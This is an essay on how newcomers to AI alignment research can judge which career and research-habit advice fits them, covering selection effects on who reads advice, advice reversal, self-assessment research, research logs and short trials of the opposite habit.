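Suppose a newcomer searches for advice on working faster and finds an essay in favour of it. Neel Nanda has met both researchers who never start and researchers who can't stop, so some readers could well need the opposite advice. Because the newcomer went looking for the essay, they should consider slowing down. This reasoning doesn't apply to advice to learn linear algebra, since few people entering technical alignment work know too much of it. BlueDot Impact's online students are an in-between case, because they chose a course on AI safety but probably didn't choose it for Toby Shevlane's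 essay, which was on the reading list.

### Who reads an essay about speed?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose that half of all newcomers are too slow and half are too hasty. An essay in favour of speed appeals more to hasty people, so 40% of them read it, compared with 10% of the slow. Out of 100 newcomers, 5 slow ones and 20 hasty ones read the essay, so only 20% of its readers need the advice.

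| 100 newcomers | How they come to the essay | Slow readers | Hasty readers | Share of readers who need it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 slow, 50 hasty | They choose it | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| 80 slow, 20 hasty | They choose it | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 50 slow, 50 hasty | A mentor assigns it to everyone | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 80 slow, 20 hasty | A mentor assigns it to everyone | 80 | 20 | 80% |

When a mentor assigns the essay to everyone, the share of readers who need it equals the share of newcomers who are too slow. When people choose the essay themselves, hasty newcomers are four times as likely to read it as slow ones, so it suits most of its readers only if slow newcomers outnumber hasty ones by more than four to one. This is why Alexander asks whether the two groups are nearly equal. If 90% of newcomers were too slow, 69% of the people who chose the essay would still need it.

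This conclusion depends on the 10% and 40% figures, and nobody has measured such figures for alignment advice. They could be the other way round, because slow people who know they are slow may look for help, like the friend who benefited from Objectivism. If 40% of the slow and 10% of the hasty read the essay, 80% of its readers need it, and reversing it would usually be a mistake.

Advisers can also write to correct their audience's habits. Lawrence Chan thought LessWrong readers did too few experiments, so he told them on LessWrong to do more. If he was right about them, his post reached the people who needed it, and most of them would have done worse by doing the opposite. One of Alexander's commenters recommended this approach to anyone who wants to give useful advice, but expected it to be hard. The commenter suspected that many people in the rationalist community, which grew up around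 LessWrong, would benefit from being less obsessive about truth, and asked how comfortable any of them would feel saying so to the others. By late 2024, most of the people Chan had been trying to persuade agreed with him, so someone who enjoys his post today has more reason to check whether they still need its advice.

### Ignoring advice instead of reversing it

A reader who probably doesn't need some advice can ignore it. To see when doing the opposite is better, suppose that a push in the right direction saves a newcomer one month over the next year, and a push in the wrong direction wastes three. A wrong push could easily waste more time than a right one saves, since a hasty person who hurries even more may have to redo whole experiments. The table shows the average result for people whose only evidence about their own pace is that they read the essay.

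| Share of readers who are too slow | Follow the essay | Do the opposite | Ignore it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Lose 2.2 months | Gain 0.2 months | No change |
| 50% | Lose 1 month | Lose 1 month | No change |
| 80% | Gain 0.2 months | Lose 2.2 months | No change |

In the top row, doing the opposite saves one month for the 80% of readers who are hasty and loses three months for the 20% who are slow, an average gain of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 months. With these gains and losses, doing the opposite is better on average than ignoring the essay only if fewer than 25% of readers are too slow, and following the essay is best only if more than 75% are. Between 25% and 75%, readers should keep their current pace until they know more about whether they are too hasty or too slow.

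Some newcomers already work at about the right pace, which weakens the case for automatically reversing the advice. Suppose that out of 100 newcomers, 30 are too slow, 30 are too hasty and 40 are fine. If 10% of the slow group, 40% of the hasty group and 20% of the rest read the essay, it has 3 slow readers, 12 hasty ones and 8 who are fine. Only 3 of these 23 readers (13%) should follow the advice, but only 12 (52%) should do the opposite.

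These figures fit Nanda's warning better than they fit automatic reversal. He calls it an eternal problem of public advice that different people need to hear different things. He tells readers to ignore whatever doesn't apply to them, and never suggests doing the opposite. He also tells people to be ruthless about dropping less promising directions, then immediately warns them against switching all the time, so a reader who reversed his whole guide would have to reverse both pieces of advice.

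This applies only to people who have no better evidence about themselves. A newcomer whose last three projects each took a month longer than planned because of careless bugs can go by that record instead of guessing from the essays they like.

### Why personal feedback is different

The same arithmetic explains Alexander's exception for personal feedback. Suppose a mentor watches 50 slow and 50 hasty newcomers work, then tells 80% of the slow ones to speed up but mistakenly tells 20% of the hasty ones the same thing. The advice reaches 40 slow and 10 hasty newcomers, so it is right for 80% of those who hear it, compared with 20% for the essay that people chose for themselves. The mentor's advice is better because the mentor chose who should get it based on evidence about each person.

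Advice given in person isn't necessarily tailored to you. In *Beware of Other-Optimizing*, Yudkowsky describes people who find a method that works for them and then press it on a friend who seems to have the same problem they had. A mentor who overcame perfectionism might tell every mentee to hurry. In the example, that advice would be right for 50% of them, which is no better than assigning the whole group an essay. It helps to ask what the mentor has seen you do that prompted the advice, and whether they have ever told anyone the opposite.

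The exception for advice aimed at a particular person also depends on the adviser's goodwill. When a commenter on Alexander's essay repeated that people needn't reverse such advice, someone replied that this would be a disaster if the advisers didn't want the person to succeed, especially if the person believed they did. Most research mentors want their mentees to succeed, but a mentor with a paper deadline may also have their own reasons for wanting a mentee to work faster.

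### The law of equal and opposite advice

Alignment researchers often call this idea the "law of equal and opposite advice", the phrase Chan used about his own reflections. The name plays on Newton's third law of motion, and it isn't clear who coined it. Alexander describes the idea without using the name, and people had noticed long before him that popular wisdom contradicts itself. Herbert Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, pointed out that proverbs nearly always come in opposite pairs, such as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost".

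The forum user Akash and the alignment researcher Thomas Larsen ended *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*, posted in September 2022, by asking readers to consider the law. In their view, new researchers often:

1. think they have to catch up on the literature before contributing ideas
2. pursue a proxy goal, such as getting better at machine learning, without a clear idea of how it will reduce the risk from AI
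3. assume they are stupid when they don't understand something
4. rarely challenge the ideas of authority figures
5. put disagreements down to different intuitions and move on, instead of examining those intuitions
6. work on a senior researcher's agenda without understanding how it would help solve alignment
7. spend too long on the underlying maths and computer science, or on degrees in them

Akash and Larsen warn that people can overcorrect on every item on their list, for example by never spending time learning relevant maths. Under the second item, they note that someone who insists on a complete story of how their work will help may end up doing nothing. Their remedy for the sixth item is to try to solve the whole alignment problem, but Jay Bailey was already trying to do that at MATS and would have been better off sticking to engineering.

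Readers can apply the law more easily if they know who the advice is for. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor who was fairly new to alignment, commented that experts seemed to assume every newcomer was in their early twenties and had no other expertise. He thought people with successful careers behind them would be much less likely to fall into traps three to six, all of which involve other people's ideas or the newcomer's own intuitions. A professor who already challenges every authority in the field may need to hear that some of them are right. Akash, whose other username is Orpheus16, collected the post with other recommended reading the following February. The introduction described the audience more specifically, saying that the collection would probably be most useful to junior alignment researchers with up to about two years of experience (Orpheus16, 2023, *Leveling Up*).

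Other guides state at the start who their advice is for. Perez says that his criteria are for highly experimental work on language models, and that researchers can succeed in different ways, though he stands by his tips as a reasonable default. tsvibt opens by listing his background assumptions. He is writing for people who want to solve the core technical problem of designing an AI that does what humans want, which leaves out governance, recruiting and fundraising. He adds that he doesn't especially think readers should try, because the problem is very hard and stopping research on more capable AI matters more. Readers can judge whether the advice suits them more reliably from these descriptions than from their own browsing habits.

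The law can also hide a real disagreement. Another commenter on *7 traps* doubted that newcomers should avoid proxy goals and long degrees, arguing that useful innovations have come from people with a wide and deep education that took years to acquire, and that many important contributors to alignment have PhDs. Akash and Larsen had written that a person can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in six months to a year. On the commenter's view, their advice might only produce people who resemble today's successful researchers and struggle to think beyond those researchers' work. If the commenter is right, the advice is wrong for most newcomers, and saying only that some people need to hear the opposite understates the problem.

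### Does the rule apply to itself?

Alexander's readers soon applied the rule to his own essay. One concluded that people should take advice more seriously. Another used Alexander's reasoning to argue that readers of his blog already valued self-criticism to an unhealthy degree, so they would now encourage each other to be even more self-critical, while people who needed the essay would never see it.

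This is a good objection to reversing all advice automatically, since anyone who obeyed that rule would have to disobey it, but it barely weakens the checklist. There probably are comparable numbers of people who trust appealing advice too much and too little, and Alexander's readers did select themselves. Under the checklist, they should therefore consider whether they second-guess advice too often, which is sensible. Nanda's correspondent, who changed plans with every article, needed to reconsider less.

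A more practical worry is that people will reverse advice they don't like. One commenter predicted that they would tell themselves the unwelcome advice was feeding a temptation, as an excuse to do what they already wanted. Suppose a newcomer who enjoys theory keeps being told to run an experiment. They could decide that the alignment community is obsessed with experiments and that they should do the opposite. But Alexander proposed reversing only *tempting* advice, and this advice doesn't tempt them. It also came from people who had seen their work. Several of the newcomers with regrets had been given good advice and hadn't taken it, and a clever reason to reject it wouldn't have helped them.

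Reversing advice might hurt the field even when it helps the individual. A commenter suggested that people who listen to what they want to hear may hurt themselves on average but help everyone else by exploring extreme views. James March's simulations of organisations give this some support, since groups learned more when some members were slow to adopt the shared view. If every stubborn theorist and impatient experimenter moved towards the middle, the field would lose some of its variety of views.

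### The opposite of bad advice

*Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the best-known argument against learning from other people's errors by doing the opposite. There are many ways to be wrong, so avoiding one of them doesn't make a person right. Someone who always answered yes-or-no questions wrongly would be extremely useful, because reversing their answers would give the right ones, but bad reasoning isn't that consistent.

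Knowing that advice is wrong is more useful when there are few alternatives. If a researcher is only deciding whether to speed up or slow down, and speeding up is wrong, they should slow down or keep their current pace. But if exactly one of ten research agendas suits a newcomer best, learning that it isn't the one their favourite blogger recommends barely helps them choose, because if the other nine are equally likely, each has only an 11% chance of being the best.

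One of Alexander's commenters raised a similar problem, saying it wasn't obvious which of many possible opposites to choose. Jeff Kaufman answered that if following the advice would mean doing more of X and less of Y, then reversing it means doing less of X and more of Y. The commenter replied that real decisions usually involve many alternatives to X, not just Y. Kaufman thought a person could still notice which way the advice pushed them and go the other way. His definition works well for speed, and fairly well for how much to read. It doesn't work for choosing a problem, because a newcomer who moves away from one agenda still has to choose among the others.

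Three years earlier, Alexander (2011) had considered a related question in *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, using the example of a Mormon archaeologist who reports evidence that Native Americans are descended from ancient Israelites. Mormons have a religious reason to believe this, so the report is weaker evidence than it would be from somebody else. A sceptical reader can ignore the report, but shouldn't think the claim less likely than before, because the archaeologist's bias doesn't make it false.

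This is consistent with his later essay, in which readers can end up favouring the opposite of what they heard. The archaeologist's bias is evidence about the speaker, whereas in the example of the speed essay, the choice to read it is evidence about the reader and lowers the chance that they are too slow from 50% to 20%. A newcomer can use both ideas. If experimenters on a forum all praise speed, their enthusiasm is weak evidence that speed is good for research in general. If the newcomer also sought out that forum because they like working fast, they have a separate reason to think the advice isn't for them.

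### Better rules instead of a push

Simon complained that proverbs come in contradictory pairs, with no indication of which one to use. He found the same fault in the management theory of his day. Experts said that a manager should supervise only a few people and that decisions should pass through as few levels as possible. These principles conflict in a large organisation, because smaller teams mean more levels. Simon showed how a consultant could recommend opposite changes to a small health department, depending on which principle they applied. Supporters of small teams suggested three, five or even eleven people per manager, without explaining how they chose the number.

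One LessWrong user accepts Alexander's premise that the people most inclined to follow a piece of advice are often the ones it helps least, but argues that most advice tells people to adjust a bias, such as giving in to peer pressure, without helping them recognise when they have gone wrong. Reversing the advice doesn't solve this problem, because it only swaps one proverb for its opposite. The user thinks it would be more useful to teach people the signs of groupthink, and which situations depend on getting along with others and which on getting the right answer.

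Commenters on Alexander's essay made similar proposals. One wanted people to describe a target instead of pushing in a direction, so that everyone could see which side of it they were on. For the same reason, another liked the Talmud's habit of giving numbers, but mostly failed to come up with numbers for Alexander's examples.

Empirical alignment researchers can sometimes do better with a rule that corrects opposite mistakes, because they don't need to know which one they tend to make. Nanda tells newcomers on practice projects to change approach if they go two hours without learning anything. Under this rule, someone who would have struggled on for a week stops sooner, and someone who would have given up after twenty minutes keeps going. Jacob Steinhardt's method of starting with the step that has the highest chance of failing per day of work is useful in a similar way. It leads to a quick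 test in one project and a year of theory in another.

These rules work only when there is something to measure, such as hours without learning or the chance that a step fails. A researcher trying to work out what it means for an AI to have a goal may not be able to tell whether they learned anything in the past month. Until someone finds a usable rule for such work, advisers can only encourage readers to persist or to give up, and readers will have to judge which encouragement they need.

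Comparing two opposing pieces of advice can also show that the reader doesn't need to reverse either one. A contributor to LessWrong's *Paradoxical Advice Thread* looks for principles that sound right separately but seem to conflict, and sometimes finds that each is about a different trade-off. The same is true of much of the advice on speed and depth.

Some advice is good at one stage of pursuing a goal and bad at a later one, a pattern Scott Young describes in *Advice Reversals* (2016). Shevlane's advice to let senior people rank your ideas is an example, because he thinks researchers can trust themselves more as they gain experience. Nanda's advice to put off most reading until after a few small projects is another. A newcomer who did well by following either might need to do the opposite two years later, even if their temperament hasn't changed.

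### Blame in both directions

A person who knows two opposite pieces of advice can always find fault. One of Alexander's commenters grew up hearing "if at first you don't succeed, try, try again" and also that insanity is doing the same thing over and over and expecting different results. The same people quoted the first when the commenter began to give up on something and the second when the commenter tried harder and failed again. When the commenter stopped to look for a different approach, the response was a third saying, about just going for it. The commenter eventually began answering all pithy advice with its opposite, which "won me no friends and much punishment".

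The same thing could happen to a newcomer. If they drop a project after two weeks and a rival later succeeds with it, an adviser can say they should have gone deeper. If they stay for a year and it fails, the adviser can say they should have failed fast. Simon noted that proverbs are ideal for justifying what someone has already done, and they work equally well for criticising it. The law of equal and opposite advice makes this easier, because an adviser who has said that some people need the reverse can never be shown to have given bad advice.

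Another commenter suggested asking why the attempt failed. If something unforeseen went wrong, the person should make a new plan that allows for it. If they didn't put in enough effort, they should try again. If the task was simply very difficult, they should decide whether the reward is worth another attempt at the same odds. The commenter admitted that these cases make the rule too long to be a motto.

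A newcomer can also ask for the adviser's judgement before the result is in. At the start of a three-month project, they might ask what results at three weeks would lead the adviser to recommend stopping, and write down the answer. If the adviser says that the method should beat a simple baseline on at least one dataset by then, and it does, the newcomer has a good reason to continue. If the project later fails, they can look back at the note and see that continuing was reasonable by the adviser's standard.

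## How can researchers tell which advice fits them?

Neel Nanda advises readers to use what fits and ignore the rest, which assumes that they probably know how their own research tends to go wrong. Some do, like the graduate who kept changing plans and recognised the habit as soon as Nanda described it. But Alex Turner was near the end of his PhD before he decided that trying to catch up on maths had been a mistake, and the junior researcher held on to a favourite idea despite knowing the usual warning about getting attached.

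### How well people judge their own abilities

Psychologists have studied the closely related question of whether people know how good they are at things. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of studies that compared people's ratings of their own ability with an outside measure, such as a test score or a supervisor's assessment. The studies involved more than 330,000 people, according to Iowa State University (2014).

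The average correlation between people's ratings of their own ability and their actual ability was 0.29, where 0 would mean the two were unrelated and 1 would mean they rose exactly in step. If ratings and ability follow a joint bell curve with correlation *r*, someone who rates themselves above average has a ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π chance of being right. For 0.29, that is about 59%, only a little better than a coin toss.

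People judged themselves better in some conditions than in others.

| Comparison | Higher correlation | Lower correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How narrow the ability is | Specific: 0.28 | Broad: 0.18 |
| How others measure it | Objective test: 0.30 | Someone's opinion: 0.22 |
| How well people know the task | Familiar: 0.32 | Unfamiliar: 0.26 |
| How complicated the task is | Simple: 0.32 | Complex: 0.20 |
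| When people rate themselves | After the task: 0.29 | Before it: 0.27 |

Each row draws on only two to eight meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan didn't formally test the differences, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The extremes are easier to interpret. The correlation was 0.63 for ability in a foreign language, where people constantly find out whether others understand them. It was 0.09 for nonverbal skills such as spotting liars, where people rarely learn whether they were right.

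Nanda notes in *My research process* that feedback on experiment design often comes within minutes or days, while feedback on problem choice can take months or years. Newcomers can therefore probably judge how quickly they write working code more accurately than their taste in problems.

The last row is discouraging for anyone who expects to learn their weaknesses just by doing projects. Zell and Krizan suggest that people's opinions of themselves affect how a task feels, so someone with a low opinion of themselves finds it harder than someone with a high opinion who does equally well. A newcomer could therefore finish six projects without changing their opinion of themselves.

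These are studies of ability, though, and Nanda is talking about habits. Zell and Krizan excluded research on how well people know their own personalities. Most people who read all day presumably know that they do, but it's harder for them to know whether they read too much, and the synthesis offers only indirect evidence about that.

A correlation can also hide a mistake that everyone makes, which is one reason *Beyond the Correlation Coefficient in Studies of Self-Assessment Accuracy* (2014), a commentary on the synthesis, recommends measuring bias as well. If every newcomer overestimated their weekly time on experiments by ten hours, their estimates would correlate perfectly with their actual hours, but someone who ran no experiments would believe they spent ten hours a week on them. The commentary adds that people can learn about themselves from what they know about human nature in general.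 For example, a former academic who doesn't feel over-prepared might still consider that Nanda has seen many academics read for months before writing any code.

### Keeping a record

Time is the easiest thing to record. Nanda suggests tracking it for a day or two every so often, then asking where it went and how to do the same work 10% faster. One of his readers found research tasks unusually hard to categorise. An hour spent reading a paper to fix a bug, for example, could count as reading or as experimenting. But a few rough categories should be enough to show whether experiments take up 10% of someone's week or 60%.

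A two-day log is too short to reveal a habit of abandoning projects. In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, Schulman (2020) recommends keeping a notebook with an entry for every day, as he had done through five years of graduate school and two years at OpenAI. Every week or two, he summarizes the entries and often checks whether he followed up on the previous week's ideas. A researcher who looks back over several months may find a few half-finished projects and no notable result.

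Schulman's rule of thumb for reading such a record is that lots of small dead ends are fine, but most of the time should have gone into projects that produced something, such as a paper or a blog post. Researchers who spent a large share of their time on projects that hadn't clearly failed, but that they dropped for a newer idea, should try harder to finish things.

Schulman thinks switching projects too often is a more common mistake than switching too rarely. But Nanda tells newcomers who are moving on to longer projects to drop one after a sprint of a week or two unless it looks truly promising. Schulman was writing about machine learning, where one wrong detail can make a good idea seem to fail, while Nanda's readers usually get results faster and are still practising. Newcomers who aren't sure whose advice to follow can go through their notebook and write down why each project ended.

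Written plans make the record more useful. Nanda sets an overall goal for the coming months and smaller ones for the coming weeks and the next few days, and recommends estimating how long each step will take. He expects people to depart from the plan a lot. When a step planned for two days takes six, researchers can check the record to see whether the extra four days went on bugs, waiting for a computer or unnecessary reading.

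He also recommends writing down predictions and checking them later. Suppose a newcomer is 80% sure of each of 20 predictions about separate experiments, and 11 come true. If 80% were the right level of confidence, 11 or fewer would come true only about 1% of the time, so the newcomer is almost certainly overconfident about this kind of experiment. They could find this out in a month in a field with quick experiments, but someone who chooses one research problem a year would need 20 years to collect as many results.

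Records are useful only if researchers review them. Nanda wants researchers to stop at least once a day to ask whether they are working on the most important thing, and to do a longer review each week of what took the most time, what blocked them and how they could avoid repeating their mistakes. He tells newcomers to spend at least an hour on a post-mortem after each practice project, going over what they tried, what worked and what they would do differently. A single post-mortem can't establish a habit, but if a newcomer writes in four out of five that they should have looked at the raw data first, they have found something to change.

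It also helps researchers to compare their pace with an outside standard. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez says that a collaborator who is doing really well discusses an idea with him one day and tells him the next day whether it worked. Even an hour-long weekly meeting should feel too short to cover all the results. Perez says he was bad at implementing ideas quickly even after about six months of research, and improved with practice. A newcomer who falls far short of this standard in the second month may therefore just be inexperienced.

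### Asking someone who has seen the work

Other people notice things that a researcher's own notes leave out, and they often judge the researcher less generously. In preliminary results from *Mentor and Undergraduate Student Comparisons of Students’ Research Skills*, undergraduates rated their own research skills higher than their faculty mentors rated them.

Mentors' views of a student's skills may also be wrong. In *Faculty mentors’, graduate students’, and performance-based assessments of students’ research skill development*, Feldon, Maher and colleagues (2014) compared graduate students' and mentors' views of the students' skills with each other and with independent scores for the students' written research proposals. Students and mentors mostly picked out different skills as strengths or weaknesses. When they picked the same skill, they disagreed about the student's ability in 44% of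 cases in the autumn and 75% in the spring. In most categories, neither group's views matched the proposal scores more often than chance would predict.

A mentor sees things that a written proposal doesn't show, such as how someone reacts when an experiment fails, but the mentor's general impression can still be wrong. It's probably better for a newcomer to ask about one piece of work. For example, a mentor can read the notes from last week's experiment and say when they would have stopped, and the newcomer can check whether stopping then would have lost anything.

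Nanda thinks that mentors usually have better general judgement about research, but that researchers know far more about their own particular problem, sometimes enough to make better decisions than a very senior person. Suppose a mentor sees two weeks without an experiment and suspects that the newcomer is avoiding experiments. The newcomer knows they spent those weeks fixing wrong labels in a third of the dataset, but the mentor may know a way to do that in two days. Each has information the other needs, so they should look at the log together.

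### Two six-week logs

Here are two invented logs, each from a newcomer to empirical research.

| | 120 hours of reading, 10 hours of experiments | Nine projects begun, none checked for a simpler explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Test something this week | Keep testing quickly, but slow down when a result looks good |
| Reading | Read only what the next experiment needs | Read a little more, mainly about known flaws in the methods |
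| Deference | Unclear without knowing who chose the reading | Borrow an experienced person's checks |
| Still unknown | Why there were so few experiments | Why each project ended |

The first newcomer worked about 22 hours a week, for a total of 130 hours. That is still within the roughly 200 hours Nanda allows for the basics, so they haven't necessarily spent too long preparing. The bigger concern is that reading took up 92% of the time, leaving ten hours, enough for only five two-hour experiments.

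There could be a good explanation. A biologist might have spent most of those 120 hours learning linear algebra, which they need. The newcomer might have been waiting for a mentor's project to be ready, as Jay Bailey was at MATS. If they were doing conceptual research, the number of their own proposals they had written down and tried to break would be a more informative measure than hours of experiments.

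The log also can't show whether this person defers too much. They may be thinking independently if they chose the papers themselves and filled the margins with objections. But if a senior researcher chose every paper and the notes only summarise them, this person could start writing down one disagreement with each paper. That would take a few minutes per paper and give them something to test.

The second newcomer's nine projects in six weeks come to a little over three working days each, which is within Nanda's range for practice projects and a normal pace for a beginner. The problem is that they never looked for other explanations for their results. Suppose one project produced a classifier that seems to detect when a language model is lying. If the lies in the dataset happen to be longer than the true statements, the classifier may only be measuring length. Comparing it with a rule that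 uses only length might take ten minutes.

The more results a researcher leaves unchecked, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If four of the nine projects had exciting results, and each result had a 50% chance of being wrong, the chance that all four were right would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Nanda recommends setting a five-minute timer before testing a hypothesis and listing the ways it could be false. This newcomer could also ask someone experienced which checks they always run, and could adopt those checks on trust without adopting that person's opinion of which problems matter.

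Whether the newcomer should change their pace depends on why the projects ended. If the seven dropped projects hit clear dead ends, the newcomer was failing fast, and there may have been few results to check. If they dropped the seven because a newer idea came along, Schulman's advice to finish things fits better. If a mentor told them to switch every time, the haste may be the mentor's. Neither log shows whether the newcomer is working on a problem that matters.

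### Trying the opposite habit

A newcomer who suspects a bad habit can try the opposite one for a few weeks. Young calls self-experimentation the surest way to test advice, although a person can test only a few things this way. The trial should have one change, a fixed length, a measure chosen beforehand and a condition for stopping early. The two newcomers might write down something like this:

| | The reader | The starter of projects |
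| --- | --- | --- |
| One change | Run an experiment for an hour each day before reading anything | Start nothing new until the last result has faced its simplest rival explanation |
| Length | Three weeks | Three weeks |
| Measure | Questions answered by their own experiments | Results that a colleague can't explain away |
| Stop early if | They can't follow their own code for three days running | A single check takes more than two days |

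A researcher who changes two habits at once will have trouble telling which one helped. The measure of success also has to be something other than the habit itself. If the change is to spend more hours on experiments, for example, counting those hours can't show whether the researcher learned more. Choosing the measure beforehand keeps them from picking one that happened to improve.

Even a careful trial detects only large effects. Suppose a researcher normally answers two questions in three weeks, then tries a new habit for another three. If answers come at random and the habit makes no difference, they will still answer four or more about 14% of the time, and six or more just under 2% of the time. Going from two to four is encouraging but could easily be luck. Newcomers also improve with practice, so the second three weeks may go better than the first even if the habit doesn't help. Alternating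 the old and new habits week by week partly corrects for this, because practice then improves the results of both.

Schulman suggests that people who don't want to interrupt a project spend one day a week on something completely different, though he hadn't tried this himself. This would suit a theorist who wants to find out whether experiments help, or an experimenter who never stops to ask what the results mean.

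Advice to defer to a mentor is harder to test, but newcomers can test part of it. Nanda advises them to predict what a mentor will say before asking, then find out why any answer surprised them. Whenever they and the mentor disagree about how a quick experiment will turn out, they could also write down both predictions and run the experiment. If the mentor is right nine times out of twelve, the newcomer should probably trust the mentor more about experiments of that kind.

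### What a short trial can't test

Researchers can't reliably choose between two agendas by trying each for three weeks and keeping the one with better results. The results that matter may take years, and the agenda that does better in three weeks will often just be the one with easier experiments. Someone who compared a new theory of agency with a small interpretability project this way would almost always pick interpretability, even if the theory mattered more.

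A trial is worth doing before making a commitment, because it can show whether a person likes the work and can do it. Bailey learned that interpretability didn't suit him only after he had accepted funding for it. Young points out that self-experimentation helps little when a choice rules out trying the alternatives later. A student can try a faster working pace for a month and then go back to the old one, but may not be able to return to university so easily after leaving.

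### When diagnosis becomes delay

People who prepare too much may enjoy this record-keeping. They can spend two weeks comparing time-tracking apps and designing categories, and feel that they are dealing with their habit of not starting when they are prolonging it. Nanda describes a common trap in which newcomers spend all their time looking for the optimal thing to do and forget to do anything.

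The records take little time. Ten minutes of notes a day, an hour's weekly review and an hour's post-mortem add up to just under three hours in a 40-hour week, or about 7%. Nanda typically wouldn't spend more than a few hours on a plan, and he separates planning from doing so that people can work for a while without wondering whether they chose correctly. He thinks early mistakes do little harm, because beginners get most of a project's value from what they learn.

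A newcomer can start a project right away and begin the log the same day. If they still can't tell after six weeks whether they are too slow or too hasty, they can change one habit for three weeks while continuing the project.
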